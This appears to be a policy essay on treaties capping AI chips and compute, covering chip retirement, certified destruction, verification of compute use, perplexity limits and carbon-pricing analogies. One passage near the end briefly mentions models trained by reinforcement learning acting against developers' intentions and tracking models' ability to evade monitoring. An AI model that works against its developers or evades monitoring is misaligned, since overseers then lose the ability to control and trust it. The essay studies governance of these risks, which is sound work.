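Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind many estimates of the world total, adds up sales since 2022 or later, depending on the company, and doesn't subtract retired chips. This makes little difference while sales are growing so fast. The stock is growing 3.3-fold a year, so chips more than three years old make up less than 3 percent of all the computing power ever sold. Even if owners retired a fifth of the stock every year, the true total would be only about 8 percent below cumulative sales. That gap is well within Epoch AI's margin of error, which is about a factor of 1.5 in either direction for most of its estimates.

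In its study of Nvidia, Epoch AI estimated the growth rate assuming average chip lifespans of three, five and nine years. The estimate was 2.3-fold a year in every case.

Old chips can shrink to a small share of installed computing power while staying in use. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Volta chips, which include the V100, fell from 96 percent of Nvidia's installed computing power in early 2020 to 2 percent at the end of 2024. Their share fell because Nvidia sold so many faster chips, but their total computing power was about a quarter higher at the end of that period than at the start.

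Retiring old chips also removes less computing power than retiring the same number of new ones. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold nearly 900,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023. If owners scrapped them all, the world would lose about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.4 percent of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025.

Quarterly sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

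The date of a production freeze matters even more than the retirement rate. In April 2025, *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025) projected that the world would make 11 million H100-equivalents in 2025, 25 million in 2026 and 60 million in 2027. The forecast has held up well so far, with a projected total of 18 million by the end of 2025 against Epoch AI's later estimate of about 20 million. At a retirement rate of d = 0.2, freezing production at the projected 2025 level would lead to a stock of 55 million, and freezing it at the projected 2027 level would lead to 300 million.

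Once production stopped growing, retirements would show up in the data within a few years. Until then, governments would have to set a quota without a good measurement of d.

A stock of chips that stays constant in H100-equivalents could still become more useful, because the unit measures only arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The first measure also accounts for memory and the links between chips. If owners replaced old chips with new ones of the same total speed, the measured stock would stay the same, but it could probably run more AI agents.

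### Scarce chips stay in service longer

The model assumes that d stays the same after the cap begins, but it would probably change, because a cap alters the choice that leads owners to retire chips. A data centre with 1 megawatt of power for its chips can run either 2,500 A100s at 400 watts each, which provide about 790 H100-equivalents, or about 1,430 H100s at 700 watts each. When H100s are easy to buy, the owner gains 80 percent more computing power by replacing the A100s. If a cap makes H100s unavailable, removing an A100 leaves its slot empty, so the owner will keep the A100 as long as it earns more than it costs to run.

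Suppose the Executive Council in the Scher draft sets a quota of 3 million chips a year to hold the stock at 15 million, expecting a fifth of the stock to be lost each year (d = 0.2). If scarcity lowers d to 0.1, the stock rises to about 21 million in five years and eventually to 30 million. If production stopped entirely, the stock would take 6.6 years to halve at the lower rate, instead of 3.1.

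Cars provide some evidence that owners respond this way. The United States stopped making civilian cars in February 1942. The number of registered cars fell from about 29.6 million in 1941 to 25.6 million in 1944, or less than 5 percent a year, and the average car's age rose from about five and a half years to nine over the war years. In 2021, when a shortage of ordinary chips held back car production, the share of American vehicles that owners scrapped fell by about a quarter from the year before. In Cuba, where the American embargo cut off new cars and parts from the United States, some American cars from the 1950s are still on the road.

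The comparison is imperfect because petrol and tyre rationing also made wartime Americans drive less, which helped preserve their cars. Owners of scarce AI chips would probably run them harder. And a mechanic can make a replacement part for an old engine, but nobody can do that for a logic die. Still, old chips held their value in 2026 when demand outran supply, which suggests that chips follow the same pattern.

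The Scher draft could lengthen lifetimes further by limiting research. Article VIII restricts the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, as well as advances in making them. Under these restrictions, few better chips would come along to make the old ones obsolete, and owners would retire chips mainly when they broke. Meta's H100 figures imply that at most about 11 percent would break beyond repair each year. That rate might rise with age, but the oldest H100s have been in use for only about four years, so nobody knows how they will perform after ten.

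The draft's optional production limit, which leaves room to replace ageing chips, would also be too high if chips lasted longer than expected. Scher and colleagues expect a chip to last a "few years". If the Executive Council took that to mean three, it would allow 5 million replacements a year for a stock of 15 million. If chips then lasted ten years, owners would need only 1.5 million replacements a year, and the other 3.5 million chips would add to the stock. The Council would do better to start with a low quota and raise it as it measured how many chips were actually retired.

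### Certified destruction

To count retired chips, inspectors need proof that each one is permanently out of use. The Scher draft counts broken and surplus chips as working until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. It also forbids owners to destroy chips without oversight, or to salvage or resell their parts without the technical body's permission. Each destruction must follow an approved method and end with a certificate.

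A chip counts toward the cap until its retirement is certified, so the owner has to prove that it was retired. Otherwise a party could report working chips as scrap and move them to a secret site. If owners reported retiring 3 million H100-equivalents a year and 2 percent of those were still working, 60,000 would go missing each year. After 16 months the missing chips would total 80,000, enough to finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in a year.

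Inspectors would have to watch closely as failed chips were destroyed. They couldn't identify a broken chip by running it, so a party could hand over a dummy and keep the real one. They would have to check each chip's serial number and markings against the register, and perhaps examine the die itself. On Meta's figures, a site with 100,000 H100s would have about 30 chip failures a day, so it would make sense to keep failed chips in sealed storage and destroy them in batches.

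Repairs would be more awkward, since the draft's 14-day notice rule for moving chips has an exception for emergencies but none for ordinary repairs. A data centre that sends chips back to the vendor would need standing permission, or it would lose weeks of work from each chip. The ban on salvage would also keep d from falling too far, because owners could not use parts from dead chips to keep others running.

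Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the Scher draft gives no production credit for destruction, and adding one to a fixed production quota would be a mistake. Suppose the quota is 3 million, d is 0.2, and owners get a credit for every chip they retire. Production then replaces every retired chip and adds 3 million more, so the stock grows by 3 million every year. If owners get credit for only half the chips they retire, the stock settles at 30 million, compared with 15 million without credits.

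A destruction credit works much better if it replaces the quota. A treaty could allow manufacturers to make one new H100-equivalent for each one that inspectors see destroyed. The stock could then never grow beyond its starting level, however long chips lasted, and nobody would have to forecast d. If scarcity led owners to keep old chips longer, the stock would not grow, because manufacturers could make fewer new ones.

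The exchange would have to be measured in computing power, since a B200 provides about seven times as much as an A100. A party that had kept years of broken chips could also destroy them and replace them with working ones, which would add new capacity. Negotiators could deny credit for chips that were already broken when the treaty began, but inspectors would have to identify those chips during the first inventory.

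## Capping compute use

A use cap limits the computation people do with AI chips, whoever made the chips and wherever they are. A country could own any number of chips as long as nobody used them for forbidden work. Inspectors would have to determine what the chips were doing, which is harder than counting them.

### A run, a speed or a budget

A ceiling per training run limits the size of each run. The Scher draft, for example, bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs of 10^22 or more. Scher and colleagues set the numbers low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been over the limit. But the ceiling doesn't restrict a country's total compute use. A country with a million H100s running at 40 percent of capacity could complete about 1.2 million runs of just under 10^22 FLOP in a year,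 and none would need approval.

A speed limit restricts how many operations a cluster can do each second. Miotti would ban clusters above 10^19 FLOP/s, and Aguirre would ban those above 10^20. Miotti would also ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Running at 40 percent of capacity, a cluster at his speed limit would take about eight years to reach that total, so the speed limit is the tighter of his two rules. A cluster at Aguirre's limit would reach it in under ten months at the same share of capacity. If a speed limit applies to the chips' rated speed, inspectors can check it by counting chips. A limit on actual speed would let owners keep more chips and run them slowly, but somebody would have to meter the chips continuously.

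A total budget would cap the computation that a country or company does in a year, either overall or for a given purpose. The Scher draft has no such budget. In a related proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) calls for AI companies to log all their chip-hours, sort them by purpose, publish the split (perhaps every two weeks) and have an outside auditor check it. Companies could then slow down by moving chips from "capabilities" work, such as training stronger models and testing new algorithms, to serving customers. In the paper's example, capabilities work falls from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent.

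A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities work is weaker than a fixed budget when total compute is growing. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If its computing power also grows fourfold a year, capabilities work would be back to its original amount of compute about ten months after its share was cut from 66 to 20 percent. A budget in FLOP would not loosen in this way, but governments would have to agree on the number and decide whether companies could trade their allowances.

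### Why limit use at all

Caps on production or installed chips make chips scarcer for hospitals as well as for frontier laboratories. A cap on the compute used in training runs affects only the laboratories, because a hospital running a diagnostic model uses far less compute than the cap allows. Scher and colleagues chose a use limit largely for this reason.

This is a good argument if inspectors can tell training from running a model, and one training run from several, and if the number of operations is a reasonable guide to danger. Recent changes in how companies build AI have weakened all three assumptions.

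### Training a model and running it

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers inside it, while inference leaves them unchanged. The two also produce different traffic between chips. In ordinary training, thousands of chips each calculate how the weights should change and must repeatedly combine their results. Chips used for inference need to send out only the model's answers to users.

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could use this difference by limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips. They give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. If such a group writes 250,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second at four bytes each, it needs an outside link of one megabyte a second. Training a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, produces 200 gigabytes of changes every time the chips combine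 results. Sending those changes over the same link would take 2.3 days, so a training run with 10,000 such exchanges would take 63 years.

The margin is smaller than it looks, because researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. If they cut communication a hundredfold, the 63 years would shrink to under eight months. A treaty body would therefore have to test its bandwidth limit against the best known training methods and tighten it as those methods improve.

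Reinforcement learning is a harder case. In this stage of training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference and can take much of the computation. Chips behind a slow link could do this work and send the results out as text. The link would hinder training that needs frequent updates, because new weights would be slow to reach the chips. It would do little to stop a model with fixed weights from writing training data for another model.

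A treaty could deal with this by counting computation according to its purpose. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model on text, 4 × 10^23 to generate attempts at problems and 1 × 10^23 to adjust the weights afterwards. The total of 1.3 × 10^24 exceeds the Scher draft's upper limit, but if the attempts count as inference, the total falls to 9 × 10^23, below the limit. Dean and Larsen's log records whether the output of inference feeds into training. In one of their examples, 2 percent of a company's compute serves customers and also produces text that the company later trains on. An inspector who classified chips only by their traffic would miss the link to training.

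Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers or by running many copies together, and a ceiling on training compute does not cover this use. A common rule of thumb is that a model does two operations per weight for each token it writes. By that rule, 10,000 copies of a model with 100 billion weights, each writing a million tokens a day, use about 7 × 10^23 FLOP in a year.

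If a model is dangerous to run, governments need to limit inference as well. A speed limit or a compute budget could do this, but it would also restrict harmless work such as a hospital's unless officials checked what each customer was doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. This could spare other users from the restrictions, but it only works if nobody has already copied the weights elsewhere.

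### One run or several

If a treaty caps each training run at 10^24 FLOP, a developer can stop training a model at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, release it, and resume training from the same weights a month later. If each stage counts as a separate run, the model's total training compute can grow without limit while every run stays under the cap. The treaty could instead count all the training that went into a set of weights, including earlier versions, but inspectors would then need a reliable history of each model from its first day of training.

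Even with a full history, some cases would be awkward, such as a small model that learns from a large one's answers. Negotiators would have to decide how much of the large model's training to count against the small one. Counting all of it could put a harmless model for a phone over the limit, but if they counted none, a developer could pass much of what an older, larger model had learned to a new one while using little of the new model's allowance.

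Developers also run many small experiments to find out which training methods work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the computing power available for such research explains much of the company's recent speed-up, and that this favours rules restricting research compute. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which progress in AI software depends on both research labour and compute:

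software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, cutting research compute from 66 to 20 percent of a fixed total slows software progress by about 42 percent if labour stays the same. But 2.7 times as much research labour would offset the slowdown, and AI systems can now supply some of that labour. Dean and Larsen partly address this by counting inference by AI systems doing research as capabilities work. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says his main conclusion doesn't depend on this exact equation.

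A compute cap on each run would not restrict most of these experiments. The Scher draft includes separate restrictions on research that are meant to cover them, but a government that wanted to slow research by limiting compute would need to cap total use.

### Operations and danger

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. A ban on runs above 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped any of these models. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

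The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed California's AI safety law, SB 53, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company thinks it trains more efficiently. The disclosure is also good publicity for that efficiency, but Anthropic probably isn't trying only to escape regulation, since its proposed threshold would cover more of its own models.

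About 8,000 H100s running 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of capacity can do 10^26 FLOP in a year. That is slightly below the size at which data centres become reasonably easy to find by satellite. Algorithms will also keep improving. If they improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and about 80 H100s could then train it in a year.

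Commenters on the forum LessWrong saw the problem within a day. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that secret projects would be easier than some planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan had written "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more. He argued that the effect on a treaty depends on how much compute the truly dangerous capabilities need, which nobody outside the companies knows.

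This evidence weakens the case for a high ceiling more than the case for a low one. Anthropic's figures are a serious problem for thresholds of 10^26 or 10^27, but the Scher draft's ceiling is a hundredth of the lower threshold. However, a ceiling that low covers many more developers, most of whom are doing nothing dangerous.

### Estimating use from outside

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude had typically been too high. Nesov's own estimate shows how this can happen. Analysts often start from a simple approximation:

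training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights in use × tokens of training text

Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 650 billion weights for each token and that the company trained them on 120 tokens per weight. After the disclosure, he lowered these guesses to 450 billion weights and 60 tokens per weight:

| | Weights in use | Tokens per weight | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier guess | 650 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
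| Revised guess | 450 billion | 60 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The result falls by a factor of four. Nesov ties the amount of training text to the number of weights, so any error in the number of weights enters the calculation twice. He also works backwards from what it seems to cost Anthropic to serve its customers, and this depends on how fully the company uses its chips. He had assumed 60 to 70 percent utilization and now thinks it may be about 40 percent. His revised figures could also be wrong, since he chose them to fit what Anthropic had said.

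A company's total spending is also a poor guide to the size of a single run. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour and runs at 40 percent of capacity, 10^26 FLOP costs about $210 million, or 2 percent of what You estimates Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. An outsider who knew the company's total spending exactly still could not tell whether its largest run used 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

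A fourfold error could lead a rival to accuse a compliant country of cheating or to miss a forbidden run. Only those who ran the chips have good figures. Companies usually keep these secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's had a downside. A use cap therefore needs either compulsory disclosure or devices that measure the computation directly.

### Why a use cap needs a count of chips

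A limit on clusters can enforce a limit on runs, because a small cluster takes a long time to do a large job. The table gives the time that H100s need at 50 percent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster than the 16-bit arithmetic used in most of the earlier examples:

| H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
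| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 117 days |

This is why inspectors under the Scher draft can leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents alone. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in three years 16 H100s could match the result of today's 10^24 FLOP run in 27 days. The treaty would therefore have to lower the limit on cluster size as well as the ceiling on runs.

The number of chips also tells inspectors how much computation they have to explain. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. In FLOP, the unexplained computation is:

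unexplained FLOP = chips × speed per chip × share of capacity used × time × unexplained share of chip-hours

A site with 100,000 H100s running for a year at 40 percent of capacity in 16-bit arithmetic does about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Inspectors there must account for about 92 percent of the chip-hours to rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, and more than 99.9 percent to rule out one of 10^24 FLOP. A low cap is more robust to progress in algorithms, but enforcing it at a large site requires almost perfect records.

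Dean and Larsen accept that their basic auditing method is too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's compute, the method could show whether capabilities work has fallen from 66 to 20 percent, but the error is far too large for finding a single run. For a company with a million H100s, 6 percent of a year's computation is about 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for seven runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

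A cap on compute use depends on a good inventory of chips, because computation on unregistered chips isn't counted. The cap can still work with an incomplete inventory if the missing chips are too few to do a forbidden job, or too scattered to work together on one.

### Checking what the chips do

Scher and Thiergart assume the cheater would be a well-resourced state rather than a careless company. Most of the verification methods they describe still needed years of research and development when they wrote in November 2024. More access can often make up for missing technology, so a government willing to admit inspectors could start much sooner than one that insisted on remote checks.

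| Method | What it can establish | Readiness in late 2024 | Cost to secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared workloads | What the operator says each chip did | Record-keeping is possible now, but declarations need independent checks | Moderate to high, depending on the detail |
| Repeat runs | Whether a declared job produces the declared result | Needs a data centre that all parties trust | High for code and data if that data centre leaks |
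| Power readings | Whether chips are busy and perhaps what kind of work they do | Hard to rely on against a determined state | Low, unless inspectors also need code |
| Network limits | That separate groups of chips can't easily train together | Minor changes to existing technology | Low for code, but inspectors need physical access |
| Inspectors and interviews | Whether chips and staff match the declarations | Available immediately | High for the site, lower for code |
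| On-chip mechanisms | What a chip did, or which other chips it may contact | Some versions under two years away, others longer | Potentially low |

The operator first declares how it used its compute. In Dean and Larsen's version, each entry gives the type of work, the person or account responsible, the kind of chip, the time and the chip-hours used. Entries for research also include code and datasets, while those for inference identify the model and the number of tokens. Companies would keep most of this private and publish totals, along with short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that they had classified as harmless. A treaty between rival states would need to protect this log very carefully, since it would be a detailed record of a company's research.

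Inspectors can test a declaration by repeating part of the declared computation. If the operator has saved a model's weights at regular intervals during training, an inspector can pick two consecutive saves at random, rerun the training between them with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the later save. Small differences are normal because different chips can round the same calculation differently, so the parties must agree beforehand on how large a difference to accept. If 1 percent of the entries are false, about 300 random checks give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If only 0.08 percent are false, which would be enough to hide a run of 10^24 FLOP at the site with 100,000 H100s, the same chance requires about 3,700 checks.

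Repeating the work requires giving someone else access to valuable code and data. Scher and Thiergart would do it in a data centre that every party trusts not to leak, which they call "a tall order". The United States and China would each have to believe that the other had not tampered with the building, the chips or the software.

Power readings reveal much less about a company's work. They can show that supposedly idle chips are running, which matters because Dean and Larsen's example classes 7 percent of compute as idle. They are much less reliable on their own for identifying the type of work, since a state that knew how inspectors classified the readings could try to disguise training as other work. Scher and Thiergart think temporary access to the code could help, because inspectors could record what known jobs look like on that hardware. They consider network limits more promising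 because such limits slow a large training run even if nobody recognises it.

Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and check that nobody has changed the cables. Under the Scher draft, they would begin by checking whether chips are running existing models or training new ones, which is relatively simple to determine. Interviews and whistleblower protections would add evidence that doesn't depend on instruments, and Scher and Thiergart think both are likely to work. A large secret training run needs many skilled people, any of whom might reveal it.

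One on-chip mechanism, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts a secure processor beside the AI chip. This processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to, and a protective case can destroy the chip if somebody tampers with it. Ideally, inspectors could use the processor to confirm that a job had followed the rules without seeing the job itself. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Their estimate assumed strong political support. A device that works in a laboratory would also have to withstand attacks by a state that has years to try to break it.

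A treaty would need several of these methods because they make up for each other's weaknesses. Repeat runs confirm that declared work was real but don't reveal undeclared work. Power readings and chip counts can reveal that something is missing from the log, but not what it was. Scher and Thiergart judge overall that verification is difficult but probably feasible for many agreements, even soon, if governments are determined and the monitored countries cooperate.

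### Limiting perplexity instead of computation

OpenAI has suggested measuring what training achieves. On 30 November 2026, its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards before each step up in capability. The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recommends in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use it to compare their models.

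To calculate it, a tester shows a model some text and records the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next:

loss = −average of ln(probability of the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

If the model always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. A better model has a lower perplexity. Pachocki measures this after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

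A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage over a limit on operations because it doesn't loosen when algorithms improve. If a new algorithm lets a developer train an equally good model with a third of the computation, a limit in FLOP becomes three times as loose. A commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason.

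Kaplan welcomed the idea but raised three objections. One was that perplexity misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his examples from OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

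Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The outlet notes that the two companies measure loss on different text and that Anthropic did not test every model in the same way. Small differences in score may therefore mean little, but the 15-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 is harder to dismiss.

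Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary English badly and so appear less capable than it was. They consider a perplexity limit worth having, but weaker than other ways of slowing AI.

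His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A ceiling in FLOP can avoid this problem if it counts all stages of training. (Anthropic's 10^26 figure does include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN.)

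Besides loss, Kaplan would track the capabilities of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes reporting how companies allocate their compute and having outside evaluators check the figures.

A perplexity limit would be harder to use between rival states than between companies that already share some data. Inspectors would have to test the raw model before reinforcement learning, on text that was not in its training data, and check that nobody had substituted a weaker model. Scher and Thiergart describe secure areas on chips that could run an agreed test without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. In 2024 they doubted that existing chips could protect such a test from a well-resourced state. A country could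 also refuse to admit that a model existed, and inspectors would then again have to look for the chips and electricity used to train it.

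## Who should hold the permit: lessons from carbon pricing

Whatever stage a chip treaty caps, governments have to decide which companies must report and hold the permits. The stage where those companies operate is called the point of obligation, and it can differ from the stage the treaty caps. A government could cap computation but make chip factories hold the permits, just as it can limit car exhaust by charging oil refineries. Economists have studied this choice in detail for carbon dioxide, but their main result depends on conditions that chips mostly don't meet.

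Permits for emissions from petrol could be required at many stages of the supply chain. Mansur (2012), in *Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy*, traces petrol from the oil well through about 150 American refineries, 390 wholesale depots and 105,000 filling stations to 244 million vehicles. An obligation to hold permits is called upstream if it falls near the well and downstream if it falls near the exhaust pipe.

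### Carbon pricing in Europe and California

The European Union's original emissions trading system, which started in 2005, requires those who burn the fuel to surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, or the equivalent in other gases. In 2024 the system applied to 8,704 power plants and factories, 393 aircraft operators and 3,313 shipping companies (European Commission, *Technical information*, 2025). They produce about 40 percent of the EU's emissions (European Commission, report on *the functioning of the European carbon market in 2024*, 2025).

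Cars and home boilers are too numerous for this approach, so the EU has created a second system, ETS2, that puts the obligation on fuel suppliers. According to the European Commission's *About the ETS2*, suppliers have needed permits since January 2025 and must report their emissions each year, but the system will not be fully operational until 2028. The law firm HFW cites an official estimate of about 11,400 regulated entities: 7,000 oil tax warehouses, 1,400 gas suppliers and 3,000 coal suppliers.

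California combines the two approaches in one system. Large factories and electricity suppliers have needed permits since 2013, and suppliers of petrol, diesel and natural gas since 2015.

| System | Who holds the permit | Number | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original EU system | Power plants, factories, airlines, shipping companies | About 12,400 | About 40 percent of EU emissions |
| ETS2 | Fuel suppliers | About 11,400 | Buildings, road transport, small industry |
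| California | Large plants, electricity importers, fuel suppliers | Around 400 | Roughly 80 percent of state emissions |

Moving the obligation upstream doesn't always mean fewer firms. The Commission set the ETS2 cap for 2027, the original start year, at 1.04 billion tonnes, close to the 1.03 billion tonnes that power plants and factories in the older system emitted in 2024. ETS2 has more permit holders because Europe has thousands of small fuel dealers, but they are still far easier to regulate than every driver and household.

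An upstream obligation does not hide the cost from voters. The European Environment Agency notes that EU lawmakers agreed in November 2025 to delay ETS2 by a year. Some governments want to delay it again. *Merz urges EU to stick to 2028 start of carbon price* (Clean Energy Wire, 2026) reports that Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wrote to the Commission to reject further changes. Eight countries have also warned against more delay, according to *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market* (Euronews, 2026).

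### When the point of obligation makes no difference

Suppose a government charges €50 for each tonne of carbon dioxide. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms, so the charge comes to about 12 cents per litre. If the refinery pays, it adds 12 cents to the price. If the driver pays, the refinery's price stays the same and the 12 cents goes from the driver to the government. Driving costs the same either way, so the driver has the same reason to drive less or buy a more efficient car.

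*The Design of a Carbon Tax* (Metcalf and Weisbach, 2009) argues for upstream charges because a unit of fuel emits the same amount of carbon whenever and wherever somebody burns it, and because a tax's final burden doesn't depend on who sends the money to the government. A government can therefore collect the tax wherever doing so is cheapest.

They estimate that the United States could cover 80 percent of its greenhouse gas emissions by collecting a carbon tax at fewer than 3,000 points, and almost 90 percent at modest extra cost. Their figures, mostly from 2006 to 2008, include 1,438 coal mines, 146 refineries, 55 places where natural gas crosses the border and 500 gas producers that account for over 93 percent of output. These add up to about 2,140, not counting importers of refined fuel and some smaller sources.

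Mansur shows that a carbon charge can have the same effect at different stages of a supply chain even when companies have market power. In his example, one monopolist sells fuel to another, which sells it to the public. If nobody can change the emissions from each unit of fuel, a charge on either company leads to the same final price and output. This matters for chips because a few companies dominate their design and manufacture. Nvidia's high profit margins are therefore not in themselves a reason to put the obligation on its customers.

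The equivalence holds only if each company can pass the cost on. Metcalf and Weisbach warn that regulators who set electricity prices may refuse to let a utility charge customers for permits it received free. AI chips have no such price controls, so this is probably the easiest condition for them to meet.

### A chip's harm depends on its use

Burning fuel releases a known amount of carbon, and the share that stays stored when fuel is used in other ways is fairly predictable. In the American data that Metcalf and Weisbach use, asphalt stores all of its carbon, fuels used as chemical feedstock store 62 percent and lubricants store 9 percent. A tax authority can therefore tax all the fuel and refund an average share for the carbon that is stored.

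No similar figure exists for a chip, because the same H100 can be used to train a forbidden model or read hospital scans. Suppose a twentieth of all chip-hours are dangerous, and only those cause harm, at $100 each. A charge at the factory that raised an amount equal to the total harm would average $5 per chip-hour. Dangerous users would pay a twentieth of the harm they cause, and a hospital would pay the same $5 despite causing none. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the charge would more than double the hospital's cost.

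The objection is weaker if a treaty is meant to slow the growth of AI computing as a whole. Every chip then adds to what governments want to limit, roughly in proportion to its speed, so permits at the factory would limit the right quantity. The more a treaty is meant to limit particular uses, the further downstream from the factory the permits have to apply.

### A chip works for years

Drivers burn petrol soon after they buy it, so a higher charge at the refinery affects them within weeks. A charge on new chips doesn't apply to those already in data centres, and it stays the same however heavily the owner uses the chip. If a government charges $10,000 for an H100 that then runs for five years at 40 percent of capacity, the charge comes to about $160,000 for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. At 60 percent, it falls to about $107,000.

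A charge on chip factories affects later users indirectly, by making chips scarcer and raising rental prices even for old chips. But the owner of an old chip keeps the increase, and a government that tightens the rules later can no longer control that chip.

Metcalf and Weisbach discuss a similar problem with the gases in car air conditioners, which leak slowly and may escape when somebody scraps the car. They suggest a deposit on the gas. In their example, the buyer pays $1,000 at the start, and the government refunds it in proportion to the gas that a scrapyard recovers. They would pay the refund even for old gases that were never taxed, because equipment still held the equivalent of almost 21 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

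A chip deposit could work the same way. The manufacturer would pay it and add it to the chip's price, and the last owner would get it back when inspectors certified that the chip had been destroyed. An owner whose chips disappeared would lose the deposit. This would discourage casual diversion, though a smuggler's customer might pay more than the deposit. Unlike a production credit, a cash refund would not let anyone make more chips.

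Refunds also attract fraud. Metcalf and Weisbach warn that if untaxed gas could enter the country, businesses would make it abroad just to claim the refund. For chips, the serial-number checks already needed to certify destruction would also guard against this.

### What could earn a credit

An upstream charge gives companies no reason to remove pollution after the fuel has burned. Mansur's example is sulphur dioxide from American power plants. A 1990 law limited the plants' emissions, and their owners could comply by switching to low-sulphur coal or installing scrubbers that remove the gas from the smoke. A charge on the sulphur in coal would have rewarded only the switch, and the country would probably have paid more for the same reduction.

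AI developers can also reduce danger without doing less computation, for example by protecting a model's weights from theft or monitoring what it does. A production quota gives them no credit for this. For carbon, Metcalf and Weisbach propose taxing all the fuel and giving tradable credits to companies that capture carbon dioxide and store it underground. The credits must be tradable because the company that captures the carbon dioxide may not be the one that paid the tax.

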